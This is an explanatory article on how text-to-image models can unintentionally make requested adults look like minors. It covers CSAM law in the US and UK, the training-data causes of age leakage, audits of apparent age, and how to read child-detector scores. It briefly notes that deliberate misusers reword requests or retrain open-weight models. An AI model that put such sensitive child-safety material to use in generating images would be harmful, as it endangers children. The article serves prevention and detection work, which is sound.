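# Unintended childlike appearance in AI-generated images, and detecting it before release

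## What the failure is and where it can be caught

Age-attribute leakage is an error in text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The model ties age to other traits, so it gives a generated person signs of age that nobody requested. For example, a request for a portrait of an electrician at work might produce a figure in a hard hat whom most people would take for fifteen. This is a nuisance in a company brochure, but the same error can cause a request for a sexual image of an adult to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

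### Chronological, requested and apparent age

Unlike a person in a photograph, a generated person has no birth date, and so no chronological age (time since birth) that a passport could confirm. The requested age is the age the description states ("a man of forty") or implies ("a judge"). The apparent age is the age a viewer would give the person in the image, whatever the true or intended age. Leakage is a gap between the two. If the description leaves age open, a young-looking figure doesn't contradict it, but in a sexual image that figure is still a failure, because only adults may appear there.

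Without a birth date, age can only be judged by people looking at the picture. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) used this standard even for pictures from the web, many of which show real people. Two of the researchers reviewed 10,000 images and marked an image "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18. Their rules forbade them to look up who the person was, partly because many jurisdictions include apparent age in their definition of CSAM. After discussing their differences, the two still disagreed on only 63 images. However, much of that agreement probably comes from people whose age group is obvious, such as toddlers and pensioners. Unintended childlike appearance matters most around the late teens, where age is harder to judge from a face.

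### How a model arrives at an age

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe how Stable Diffusion 1.x, a widely used family of models, generates images. A text encoder turns the description into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, an image network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a compressed picture remains. A decoder then expands that picture into pixels. The researchers write the process as x = M(p, z), where x is the image, M the model, p the description and z the noise.

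No term in that expression stands for age. If the description omits age or mentions it only weakly, the network fills it in from associations in its training pictures and captions. The program draws fresh noise for each picture, so the same description gives a different person every time, and some may look younger than others. Leakage therefore occurs at some rate, and even a hundred good pictures do not rule it out.

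Even a rare failure becomes likely when a service makes enough pictures. If each picture independently has a probability r of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n pictures is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For example, if one picture in 10,000 showed an adult as a child (an invented figure), a service would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure in 10,000 pictures and should expect about a hundred in a million.

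### Why the sexual case is so serious

Once a realistic sexual image of an apparent child circulates, an investigator cannot tell by looking at it that it was generated by accident. Police and child-protection analysts give new material special attention because it may show a child who is being abused now. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), from a child-safety organisation that builds detection tools, warns that synthetic images make those cases harder to pick out. AI-generated files remain a small share of all CSAM, but reports of them have risen steeply. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an August 2026 overview from the US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), states that the national reporting centre received about 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025. Those totals include uploads and written requests as well as finished images,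 and they do not separate accident from intent, so they measure the load on investigators rather than how often leakage happens.

Other harms come mainly from deliberate offending. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists abuse images of children the offender knows, new images of existing victims, grooming and blackmail. A leaked image need not involve any of these, but it does share another harm on the list, which is making the sexual abuse of children seem normal. NAAG considers it an open question whether a generated figure could also be recognisable as a real child from the training pictures.

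### Where the law goes by appearance

US federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography", though courts increasingly prefer CSAM. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, at section 2256 of Title 18, sets the age line at 18. It covers a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct in any of these cases:

- a real minor took part in making it;
- it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable from", that of a minor;
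- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

Under the statute, an image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person who saw it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. How the statute applies to realistic computer images therefore depends on what a viewer would think.

In 1996, Congress extended the ban on CSAM to any such image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck that wording down as unconstitutional in 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, reasoning that the ban rests on harm to the real children depicted and that a purely virtual image depicts none. In 2003, Congress changed the wording to "indistinguishable" and also passed a separate obscenity statute, section 1466A. According to NAAG, images with no identifiable child behind them fall under that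 statute. The child need not exist, but under the statute's main provision the government must show that the image is obscene, which depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value.

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images in his home. The court had misgivings about applying a 2002 precedent to present-day generators but considered itself bound by it. Charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images were not part of the appeal and remain. A federal court in Florida, however, refused to extend the protection of the home to images on a phone the defendant was carrying at a diner. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports a case in which the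 judge rejected a First Amendment challenge to charges of receiving and possessing such material.

By July 2026, at least thirty states had amended their statutes to cover AI-generated content, by NAAG's count. Most of these statutes combine a test of how the image looks with a description of how it was made. California's test is loose, requiring only that the material depict "what appears to be a person under 18 years of age", while Alabama requires an image virtually indistinguishable from a real minor.

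English law relies on appearance more openly. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the *predominant* impression despite some adult physical characteristics. This matters for leakage because a generated figure can easily combine an adult's build with a teenager's face. For a photograph of a real person, however, the prosecution must prove that the person was under 18, as the court explained in *Regina v Hashim Hussain*.

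Images that do not look like photographs come under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which applies the same test of impression and expressly includes imaginary children. Its other requirements are stricter, because the image must be both pornographic and grossly offensive or otherwise obscene. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) instructs prosecutors in its guidance to keep the two offences separate. The government expects most AI-generated images to count as pseudo-photographs, which are already illegal to make, possess or distribute.

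Elsewhere, the legal status of drawings and other fictional depictions varies, as do the terms and the penalties. The public image collections that researchers use to test child detectors mostly show only faces and leave out drawings. Kireev and colleagues chose a wider definition that counts any depiction of a human under 18 as a child, including paintings, cartoons and pictures that show only part of a body. They did so partly because some jurisdictions apply their laws to fictional depictions too, and Creţu and colleagues adopted the same definition.

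Intention has little bearing on what an image shows, but courts consider it when deciding whether someone committed a crime. The US charges in *Anderegg*, for example, all concern *knowing* conduct. The British act of 2009 gives a defence to a person who received an image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. That wording fits an unwanted message better than an image generated in response to a request for something else.

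### Accident and deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse can produce the same kind of picture, but it is a different problem because the user wants the illegal image and tries to get it by wording requests to that end or retraining the model. Retraining is mostly a risk with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. In British law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of adapting, possessing or supplying image generators optimised for CSAM, and the government says that it will not criminalise AI developers.

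Misuse and leakage need different evidence. Creţu and colleagues model a contest between a developer and a determined user, and they measure how many attempts the user needs to succeed. That measure suits misuse, but it is a poor one for leakage because the user isn't trying to produce a childlike figure. Leakage is better tested by giving a model ordinary descriptions of adults and recording how old the people in the images look. A model could pass that test on every ordinary request and still produce childlike figures for a determined user, so a low leakage rate doesn't prove safety against misuse. Detector scores are relevant to both problems, because a detector that works from the finished image doesn't rely on information about the user's intent.

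### Three points of control

A developer can act on the training data, on the model before launch, and on each image before the user sees it.

Developers can remove pictures from the training data before the model learns from them. Removing known CSAM is not enough because, as Creţu and colleagues explain, a model can combine things it has only seen separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may therefore combine the two. For this reason, Thorn and other groups recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. A model trained on fewer pictures of children should also produce fewer unintended childlike features, although this is a plausible inference that Creţu and colleagues did not set out to measure.

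Before launch, the developer can run the finished model on many descriptions and check the apparent age of the people in the results. Human viewers can do this, or the developer can use an age estimator, which is software that gives an age or age range for a person in an image. If too many adults come out looking like children, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. Asking the model for sexual images of adults and counting the failures risks producing illegal material, and US federal law has no exemption for research, so testers look for harmless substitutes.

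The last chance to catch the failure is with an output filter, which checks a picture after the model has made it and before anyone sees it. The filter cannot rely on hash matching, the standard tool for finding CSAM online, because that compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known images, and a new picture is not on the list. It needs software that judges the content, such as a child detector, which reports whether an image shows anyone under 18. A text filter can't do this either. *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models, says that the category for sexual content involving minors in OpenAI's general moderation tool works only on text. The guide recommends several layers of detection for riskier products, and a risk assessment before launch.

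"Before release" covers the last two of these points, since a company releases a model to its users and then releases each picture to the person who asked for it. An output filter protects only while the company runs the model, because people who download an open-weight model can run it without the filter. In that case, the failure can be caught only in the training data and in the tests before launch.

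### How to read a detector's score

Three numbers measure how well a detector works. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of target images that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are targets.

Kireev and colleagues tested several ways of finding children in their collection of web pictures, none of them sexual-content tests. The method with the highest recall flagged a picture if either a language model reading the caption or a commercial age estimator looking at the faces indicated a child. It reached a recall of 75.3% and a false positive rate of 8.2%. Applied to the images on which the two annotators agreed, those rates give roughly these counts:

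| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a child | 1,261 | 414 | 1,675 |
| Shows no child | 677 | 7,585 | 8,262 |
| Total | 1,938 | 7,999 | 9,937 |

Recall is 1,261 out of 1,675. The false positive rate is 677 out of 8,262. Precision, calculated from the first column, is 1,261 out of 1,938, or about 65%.

Precision depends heavily on how common the target is, and about one in six pictures in this collection shows a child. In the imaginary service that makes a million pictures of adults, only a hundred come out looking like children. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would catch about 75 of those and miss 25. It would also flag some 82,000 harmless pictures, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. The service could reduce the false positives by running the child detector only on pictures that a separate classifier has marked as sexual.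 It could also block everything the detector flags and accept that many users would lose a harmless picture, which is much easier than sending 82,000 pictures to human reviewers.

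## Why image models tie apparent age to other traits

An output filter acts on a childlike figure only after the model has drawn it. The cause is in the training pictures, where age correlates with hair, clothes, jobs and build. Researchers have tested some steps of this explanation much better than others. The best evidence for the first step, the correlation in the training pictures, is about the link between a person's age and sex.

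### Traits that occur together

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) compares what a training collection contains with what models produce. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with accompanying text. The researchers used software to find the people in it and label their apparent sex. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", they calculated what share of the pictures with that word in their captions showed women. Then they had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw each kind of person about 100 times and calculated the same share for the results.

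The two sets of figures rose and fell together, and a straight line fitted to the training figures accounted for 63–64% of the variation in the generated ones. The result was similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and supplies the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect links, where a word often appears beside another word tied to one sex. Models may also exaggerate the patterns in their data.

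This is strong evidence that co-occurrence in the training data carries over into generated pictures, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the data and retrain Stable Diffusion. They also did not label age, so it is an inference that age carries over in the same way. The inference is reasonable because the training method does not treat sex as a special case. It also has some direct support, since Creţu and colleagues found that removing pictures of children from the training data made prompts for a "woman" or "mother" less likely to produce young women.

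### Filling in an age

When a prompt leaves a trait open, an image model can strongly favor one option. *Debias Anything* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 never generated male nurses or receptionists when the prompt didn't specify gender.

Suppose an image model is trained on 1,000 captioned portraits in which headphones are more common among the younger people. If a prompt mentions headphones but not age, the model can make the person look younger than it would without the headphones.

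| Age group | Average age | Portraits | Wearing headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers under 18 | 15 | 100 | 40 |
| Younger adults | 25 | 400 | 80 |
| Older adults | 50 | 500 | 20 |
| Everyone | 36.5 | 1,000 | 140 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an age group once the trait is known:

P(age | trait) = P(trait | age) × P(age) / P(trait)

For teenagers this is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.14, or about 29%. The same calculation gives 57% for younger adults and 14% for older ones. The expected age is then 0.286 × 15 + 0.571 × 25 + 0.143 × 50, or about 25.7. Asking for headphones lowers the expected age by almost eleven years and nearly triples the share of teenagers, even though the request does not mention age.

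Adding the word "adult" helps, but only as far as the captions are reliable. Suppose the word appears in the captions of 10% of the adults' portraits and, by mistake, 1% of the teenagers', whether or not they wear headphones. In a collection a thousand times as large, "adult" alone would match 90,000 adults and 1,000 teenagers, so 1.1% of the matches would be under 18. "Adult" and "headphones" together would match 10,000 adults and 400 teenagers, or 3.8% under 18. The word "adult" sharply reduces the share of teenagers in both cases, but adding "headphones" still more than triples that share.

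A real model learns an approximation rather than storing such a table, so the pattern it learns can be stronger or weaker than the one in its training data. The arithmetic shows that even a model that copied its training data faithfully would tie apparent age to other traits.

### Where the model stores the association

A text-to-image model can store a link between age and another trait in at least two places: the text encoder and the image network. Creţu and colleagues explain that developers usually take a ready-made text encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the image network. The encoder therefore keeps associations from its own training data, and the image network learns additional ones from its training images and captions.

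The encoder's output, called an embedding, contains information about age. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) used the embeddings of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, to build controls for 52 facial attributes, including age, baldness and a fringe. *FairImagen* (2025) takes embeddings of descriptions that name an occupation, removes the part that varies with age, and adds noise so that the people in the pictures vary more. Removing that part makes sense only if the name of a job already carries some information about age.

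It's less clear how much of the leakage starts in the text encoder. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) found that attributes generally became more entangled after the encoder, as the image took shape. This suggests the encoder isn't the only cause, though the study looked at objects and the finding may not hold for faces. *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2022) started generation with a neutral description and switched to a more specific one partway through. With the right timing, this changed the requested attribute and left the rest of the picture largely alone. The best time to switch differed between attributes, so no single setting would keep them all separate.

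### Directions in the model's internal space

An image generator can represent a face as a list of several hundred numbers. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the latent space. Moving the point in one direction makes the face look older, and moving it in another adds glasses.

The angle between two trait directions shows whether changing one trait will also change the other. If n₁ and n₂ are directions of length one, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries, n₁ · n₂. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Moving a point a distance d along n₁ also moves it d × (n₁ · n₂) along n₂. With a cosine of 0.5, moving a face ten steps towards "glasses" also moves it five steps towards "older".

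Researchers first measured these angles in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) reported a cosine of 0.52 between the directions for "male" and "eyeglasses". Across 500,000 generated faces, the correlation between the two traits was 0.47. The follow-up, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), compared generated faces with the celebrity photographs used in training and found very similar correlations. Sex, age and glasses were correlated in both sets of images because older men in the photographs were more likely to wear glasses. When the researchers made a generated face older, it also tended to become male.

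Subtracting the overlap between the age direction, n₁, and the sex direction, n₂, reduced the effect. The corrected age direction is n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂, which is at right angles to n₂. Moving along it aged the face and barely changed its sex.

However, cosines predict imperfectly which traits will change together. The cosine between two trait directions is the same in either order, but in one model, adding glasses made faces look much older, while making faces older barely added glasses. In part of another model, age and glasses still changed together even though almost all the directions were at right angles. One likely reason is that ageing does not follow a straight line. *Only a Matter of Style* (2021) traced a curved path for ageing, which separated age from other facial traits much better than a straight direction did.

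The method used to find directions can also create some of the overlap. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) balanced the sample of faces used to find the directions so that the traits were uncorrelated in it. The new directions were nearly at right angles to each other, and moving along one changed other traits less. A large cosine between two directions may therefore result as much from the sample as from the generator.

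*InterFaceGAN* reports that when faces were edited to look younger, a model trained on celebrity photographs could not turn them into children, but one trained on a more varied set of faces could. The paper attributes this difference to the training data, although the two models also differed in design.

Diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, show similar entanglement. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) edited smile, glasses, age, sex and hats, and found that the unadjusted directions also strongly affected other traits. Subtracting the overlap helped here too. A weakness of the study is that it scored the changes with CLIP, which learned from web data and may itself associate glasses with age. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), a newer face-editing system, uses a dedicated network instead of such directions because the directions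 so easily alter unrelated traits.

Traits aren't always entangled. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows examples in which changing a person's sex left eyeglasses and expression unchanged. Together, these studies show that age and other facial traits can change together inside a generator. But they mostly edit faces by altering the model's internal numbers, so we can only infer that an ordinary written request has the same effect.

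### Hair, build and height

Some links between hair and age are part of what age words mean. *Text Slider* (2025), a tool for adjusting one trait at a time, defines its "elderly" setting partly by grey hair and wrinkles. Viewers use the same cues to judge age, so a model that left them out would draw unconvincing old people. Leakage occurs when a hairstyle that adults of any age might wear also makes the generated face younger. This follows from the co-occurrence account if the hairstyle is more common on young people in the training pictures, but the studies above did not measure this effect for particular styles.

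Body build has received a little more attention. *VIBE* (2026) describes an image editor with training pairs made by changing one trait of a generated person, such as muscularity. Because such edits can alter other traits, *VIBE* used an age estimator to check the results and allowed an age change of at most three years unless age was the trait being edited. That limit is sensible for a picture of a forty-year-old, but it would allow an edit to make a twenty-year-old look seventeen.

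Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, included body type among eight characteristics they studied in pictures of people at work. Their measure starts from the gap between the mix of people a model draws and a target mix, such as equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old. The gap is a Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The effect of characteristic x on characteristic y is then:

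effect of x on y = gap in y before balancing x − gap in y after balancing x

A negative result means that balancing trait x made trait y more lopsided. In one example, drawing equal numbers of male and female musicians skewed their ages. In a separate test of Stable Diffusion 1.4 across 26 occupations, correcting one characteristic made another worse in 29.4% of cases.

This is good evidence that traits interact when people use ordinary written requests. It is weaker evidence about childlike appearance, because a larger gap in age can mean too many old people as easily as too many young ones. The age groups are also too broad to separate a face of fifteen from one of twenty-five. Shukla and colleagues' software could label age only as "young", "middle" or "old". *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's paper on one of its image models, divides apparent age at 30, and the youngest group in *FairImagen*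 is roughly 18 to 30.

The argument that image models tie apparent age to height and body proportions is almost entirely inference. In a full-length portrait with nothing to give scale, viewers judge height partly from proportions, which change as children grow. A model asked for a short adult could therefore draw the proportions of a younger person. Neither *VIBE* nor Shukla and colleagues report a test of this.

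### Women shown as younger than men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men in every collection.

The finding that women appear younger than men in these images does not depend on one way of judging age. For Google and Wikipedia images of occupations and social roles, three people classified each face by age group. For other collections, software estimated the ages. For some celebrity photographs, the researchers used the person's true age when the picture was taken. In those photographs, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. US census data show no such systematic difference in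 the workforce.

Language models showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an older model from OpenAI, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (correlation 0.87). In résumés written by ChatGPT, applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names.

Guilbeault and colleagues did not test an image generator. The co-occurrence account predicts that a generator trained on similar web pictures will draw women younger than men, and a text encoder trained on similar text might add to the effect. Researchers can check this by measuring the ages of generated people, as *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) did for requests that stated an age. The web findings don't show that women are drawn as children. In the celebrity photographs, the most common age for women was in the twenties.

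A modest difference in average apparent age can greatly change how many generated adults look under 18. Suppose the apparent ages of generated men follow a bell curve with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 8 years (invented figures). About 1.7% would look under 18. If women had the same spread but a mean of 30, 6.7% would, or about four times as many. Apparent ages in actual images may not follow a bell curve, so the difference in averages can't predict how many will look under 18, but it is a reason to test images of women and men separately.

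Tuning after the main training might have a similar effect. Developers tune generators with reward models, which score pictures according to human preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited photographs of faces and found that several reward models gave higher scores to more attractive versions. If people also tend to rate younger faces as more attractive, tuning could make generated people look younger, but that last step is conjecture.

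### Combining things seen apart

Co-occurrence cannot explain every failure. If no teenager in the invented collection wears a hard hat, Bayes' rule gives a teenage electrician a probability of zero. A model might still draw one by combining a young face from some pictures with a hard hat from others, an ability called compositional generalisation. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of an avocado-shaped chair, which a model can draw without having seen one.

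Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models on simple shapes to study when they can draw combinations of traits that were missing from their training data. One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. Models trained on 75% of the combinations drew all the missing ones correctly. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy, so variety mattered more than quantity. In a related test with about 15,000 training pictures each time, accuracy on missing combinations was near 40% if each shape had appeared in only two colours, and 100% if it had appeared in six or more.

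Some pairs of traits combined badly, and shapes are far simpler than people. Still, *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) found that diffusion models can also combine human facial attributes in ways that are rare in the real world. Web pictures show faces of all ages with many different clothes, settings and activities, and this kind of variety helped in the experiments with shapes. A model can therefore probably put a childlike face into a scene where its training data contained only adults, though these studies did not test this.

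The models were much worse at going beyond the range of a single trait. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they reliably drew circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed from 27 pixels up. They could also draw a radius of 3 pixels, but not 1. If age behaves the same way, a model trained only on images of adults would struggle to draw a small child but might still draw someone who looks slightly younger than its youngest examples. If those examples were eighteen, the figure would look sixteen or seventeen.

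## Experiments that measure the age of people in generated images

Researchers measure how old people look in a model's images by generating many images from fixed prompts and recording each person's apparent age. In some audits, the prompts specify an exact age, and researchers check how closely the images match it. In others, the prompts don't mention age, and researchers check which ages the model generates most often.

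### Requests for an exact age

In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov and colleagues wrote 12,960 descriptions of selfies, each naming an age, a sex and a nationality. The descriptions covered 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78, with equal numbers of male and female subjects. FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a version of SDXL tuned for realism each generated one portrait per description, for a total of 38,880.

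The researchers then estimated the ages of the people in the portraits using MiVOLO-D1, which is publicly available, and JAM, a proprietary estimator that their company uses in its products. They compared each estimate with the requested age. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between the two ages, regardless of which is higher.

| Model | Error by MiVOLO-D1 | Error by JAM |
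|---|---|---|
| SDXL, tuned for realism | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.89 | 3.58 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.26 | 4.68 |

A four-year error can make a twenty-year-old look sixteen, though it matters little for a sixty-year-old. The correlation between requested and estimated age was above 0.95 for every model and estimator, but the requested ages ran from 10 to 78, and correlation over such a wide range can be high even when individual ages are imprecise. Within a single decade, the correlation was much lower. By JAM's estimates, the correlation for FLUX was 0.38 for people in their twenties and 0.20 for those in their thirties.

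For requested ages of 10 to 19, JAM's average error was 1.9 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.8 years with FLUX. Novikov and colleagues suggest that errors are often lower for young people because the models tend to make everyone look youthful. If so, the same tendency would make young adults look like teenagers, even when the error for teenagers is low. The age group also mixes children with adults of 18 and 19, so its average error doesn't show how often those adults looked under 18.

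The errors differed by sex and region. By JAM's estimates, men generated by FLUX looked 2.2 years older than requested and women 0.7 years older. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, men looked 0.3 years younger than requested and women 1.1 years younger. In both models, women looked younger than men of the same requested age, as they do in web images. The tuned version of SDXL made people from African countries look about two years too young and people from Asian countries 2.6 years too young, while North Americans often looked too old.

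The researchers also counted large misses, where the estimated age was more than 11 years from the requested age. By JAM's estimates, 2–3% of the faces from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were more than 11 years too young, and 3–5% were more than 11 years too old. This threshold is too wide to detect most leakage. A woman requested at 25 who looks 17 is only eight years off, so she would not count as a large miss.

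*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) examines adultification, the tendency to see Black girls as older and less innocent than white girls of the same age. The researchers requested images of Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18 from four models, with 360 images per model. After finding that automated methods did not describe the images faithfully, they had 192 people in the United States estimate the ages, with six estimates per image.

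Among the figures requested at 18, the Black ones looked 2.2 to 3.5 years older than the white ones in three of the four models, and the fourth showed no significant difference. For one model and one type of description, the estimated ages of figures requested at 18 averaged 15.9. This is the most direct evidence in these audits that a model can be given an adult age and still draw people who look under 18. The result is narrow, because 18 is the youngest adult age and the requests called the 18-year-olds girls rather than women, which may have made them look younger.

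### Requests that leave age open

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked eight publicly available models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, for portraits of a person. Each request named one of six emotions or no emotion. The researchers collected 1,000 faces per model for each wording, 56,000 in all, and used FairFace, a widely used face classifier, to sort them into five age groups. The table shows the three largest groups.

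| Emotion requested | Aged 10–19 | Aged 20–39 | Aged 40–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 80.3% | 7.5% |
| Happy | 7.6% | 86.4% | 5.5% |
| Surprised | 3.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| Sad | 2.1% | 77.0% | 19.9% |
| Fearful | 1.1% | 75.3% | 21.0% |
| Disgusted | 0.4% | 56.3% | 40.8% |
| Angry | 0.3% | 40.4% | 53.8% |

When the request was for an angry person, the people generated most often looked middle-aged, although the request did not mention age. This shows directly that an ordinary written request can change apparent age through an unrelated trait, which studies of models' internal spaces could only suggest. Every emotion in this experiment lowered the share of apparent teenagers, but other traits may not.

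Most of the apparent teenagers in the neutral portraits (11.6% of all faces) came from one model, which drew girls and young women in the 10–19 group more than 60% of the time. That model must have produced at least 600 of the 924 faces in the group, so the rate for the other seven models together was below 5%. These faces are not errors, because "a person" can be a teenager, but they show that an average over several models can hide one whose people look very young by default.

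Small changes of wording also affected how old the people looked. Requests for an "unhappy" person tended to produce older faces than requests for a "sad" one, and the age difference was considerable in two of the models. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore miss a problem that appears with a near-synonym.

The average age of the people in a model's images also depends on how many are women and how many are men. The model with the young default drew women 95% of the time, while another drew them 3% of the time. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) show in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* that a small change to the prompt can shift this mix. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods, then generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL. Women made up 73% of the results when the researchers asked for a person,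 but 23% when they asked for a competent person.

If a model draws women younger than men, adding "competent" to the prompt would raise the average age by producing more men, even if neither sex looked any older. Weinmann and colleagues could not test this because they did not measure age. They recorded sex, smiling, head tilt and how much of the picture the face filled. A general bias audit cannot replace an age audit, since even this careful study missed the trait that matters for leakage.

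*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares the ages of men and women in pictures of people at work from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram. Signs of ageing, such as grey hair and wrinkles, appeared in 29.8% of the men and 15.6% of the women. Only one of the women drawn by DALL·E 3 showed any. This supports the finding that generators draw women younger than men, but a face without wrinkles could be that of a thirty-year-old or a fifteen-year-old.

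Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used two openly available models to generate 5,984 images from descriptions of attractive, unattractive and neutral features. People rated 1,200 of the images, with three ratings each, choosing from seven age bands, the lowest being under 18. They placed 74% of the images in what the paper calls a younger age demographic and rated non-binary people as especially young. The 74% figure does not separate apparent minors from young adults.

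### The age estimator as a biased ruler

Most of these figures depend on software that makes mistakes of its own. Let R be the age requested, A the apparent age, and E the age that the software estimates. Then:

E − R = (A − R) + (E − A)

The model's error is the apparent age of the person in the image minus the requested age, and the estimator's error is the estimated age minus the apparent age. An audit that records only the requested and estimated ages measures the sum of these errors and cannot show how much of it comes from the model.

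A consistent bias in the estimator shifts the averages. JAM's estimates suggest that FLUX made women look 1.5 years younger than men, relative to the ages requested. If, hypothetically, JAM judged women's faces but not men's to be one year younger than they look, only half a year of that gap would come from FLUX. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is less accurate for women than for men, so such a bias is plausible.

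Random errors in the estimator exaggerate the number of extreme results. Suppose the differences between estimated and requested age follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five years, which is close to what Novikov and colleagues found. Among people meant to be 25, about 8% would then have an estimated age under 18. But if the estimator's own errors have a standard deviation of four years and are independent of the model's, the model's errors have a standard deviation of only √(5² − 4²) = 3 years. In that case only 1% of the people would really look under 18, and the audit would have overstated the failure rate eightfold. An estimator can also miss failures, for example by estimating a childlike face's age as 22.

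The choice of age classifier can affect the results more than the choice of image model. Wei and colleagues ran three classifiers on the same 40,000 generated faces and counted an answer as correct if it matched the requested age group. FairFace was correct for 71% of the faces, and the other two for 40% and 37%. Since all three were given the same images, the differences in accuracy must come from the classifiers.

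It is harder to tell whether FairFace's remaining errors come from FairFace or from the image models. Wei and colleagues noticed that faces requested as teenagers often looked the same as faces requested as young adults, and they attribute this to the image models. That is plausible, but it would mean that the requested age is not a reliable guide to how old a face looks around the age of 18. When FairFace puts a face requested as a young adult in the 10–19 group, it may be classifying the picture correctly.

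Comparisons between two sets of pictures are more reliable than absolute age estimates. If a classifier judges every face to be three years too young, that bias largely cancels out when researchers compare angry faces with neutral ones, provided the classifier makes the same errors with both expressions. Wei and colleagues checked 4,000 faces for each emotion and found little confusion between young, middle-aged and old, which supports the shift towards middle age. Because "young" included everyone under 40, the check does not show that FairFace separates teenagers from young adults equally well for every expression.

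### Second estimators and human raters

A second age estimator helps show which results depend on the choice of estimator. Errors were largest for FLUX's portraits with both MiVOLO-D1 and JAM, so that result probably reflects the model. The tuned SDXL was clearly more accurate than Stable Diffusion 3.5 when measured with MiVOLO-D1, but there was almost no difference with JAM. The rates of large errors also differed. JAM's figures for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 add up to 5–8% of faces, whereas the share for FLUX was above 8–10% with MiVOLO-D1. Even when two estimators give similar results, they may share a bias if they were trained on similar photographs.

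Human raters come closer to what an audit of leakage needs because they estimate apparent age directly, but they don't always agree. Dinkar and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.67 for age and 0.77 for skin tone. All 60 raters were women or non-binary people aged 20 to 35 living in the UK, so other viewers might judge the same faces differently.

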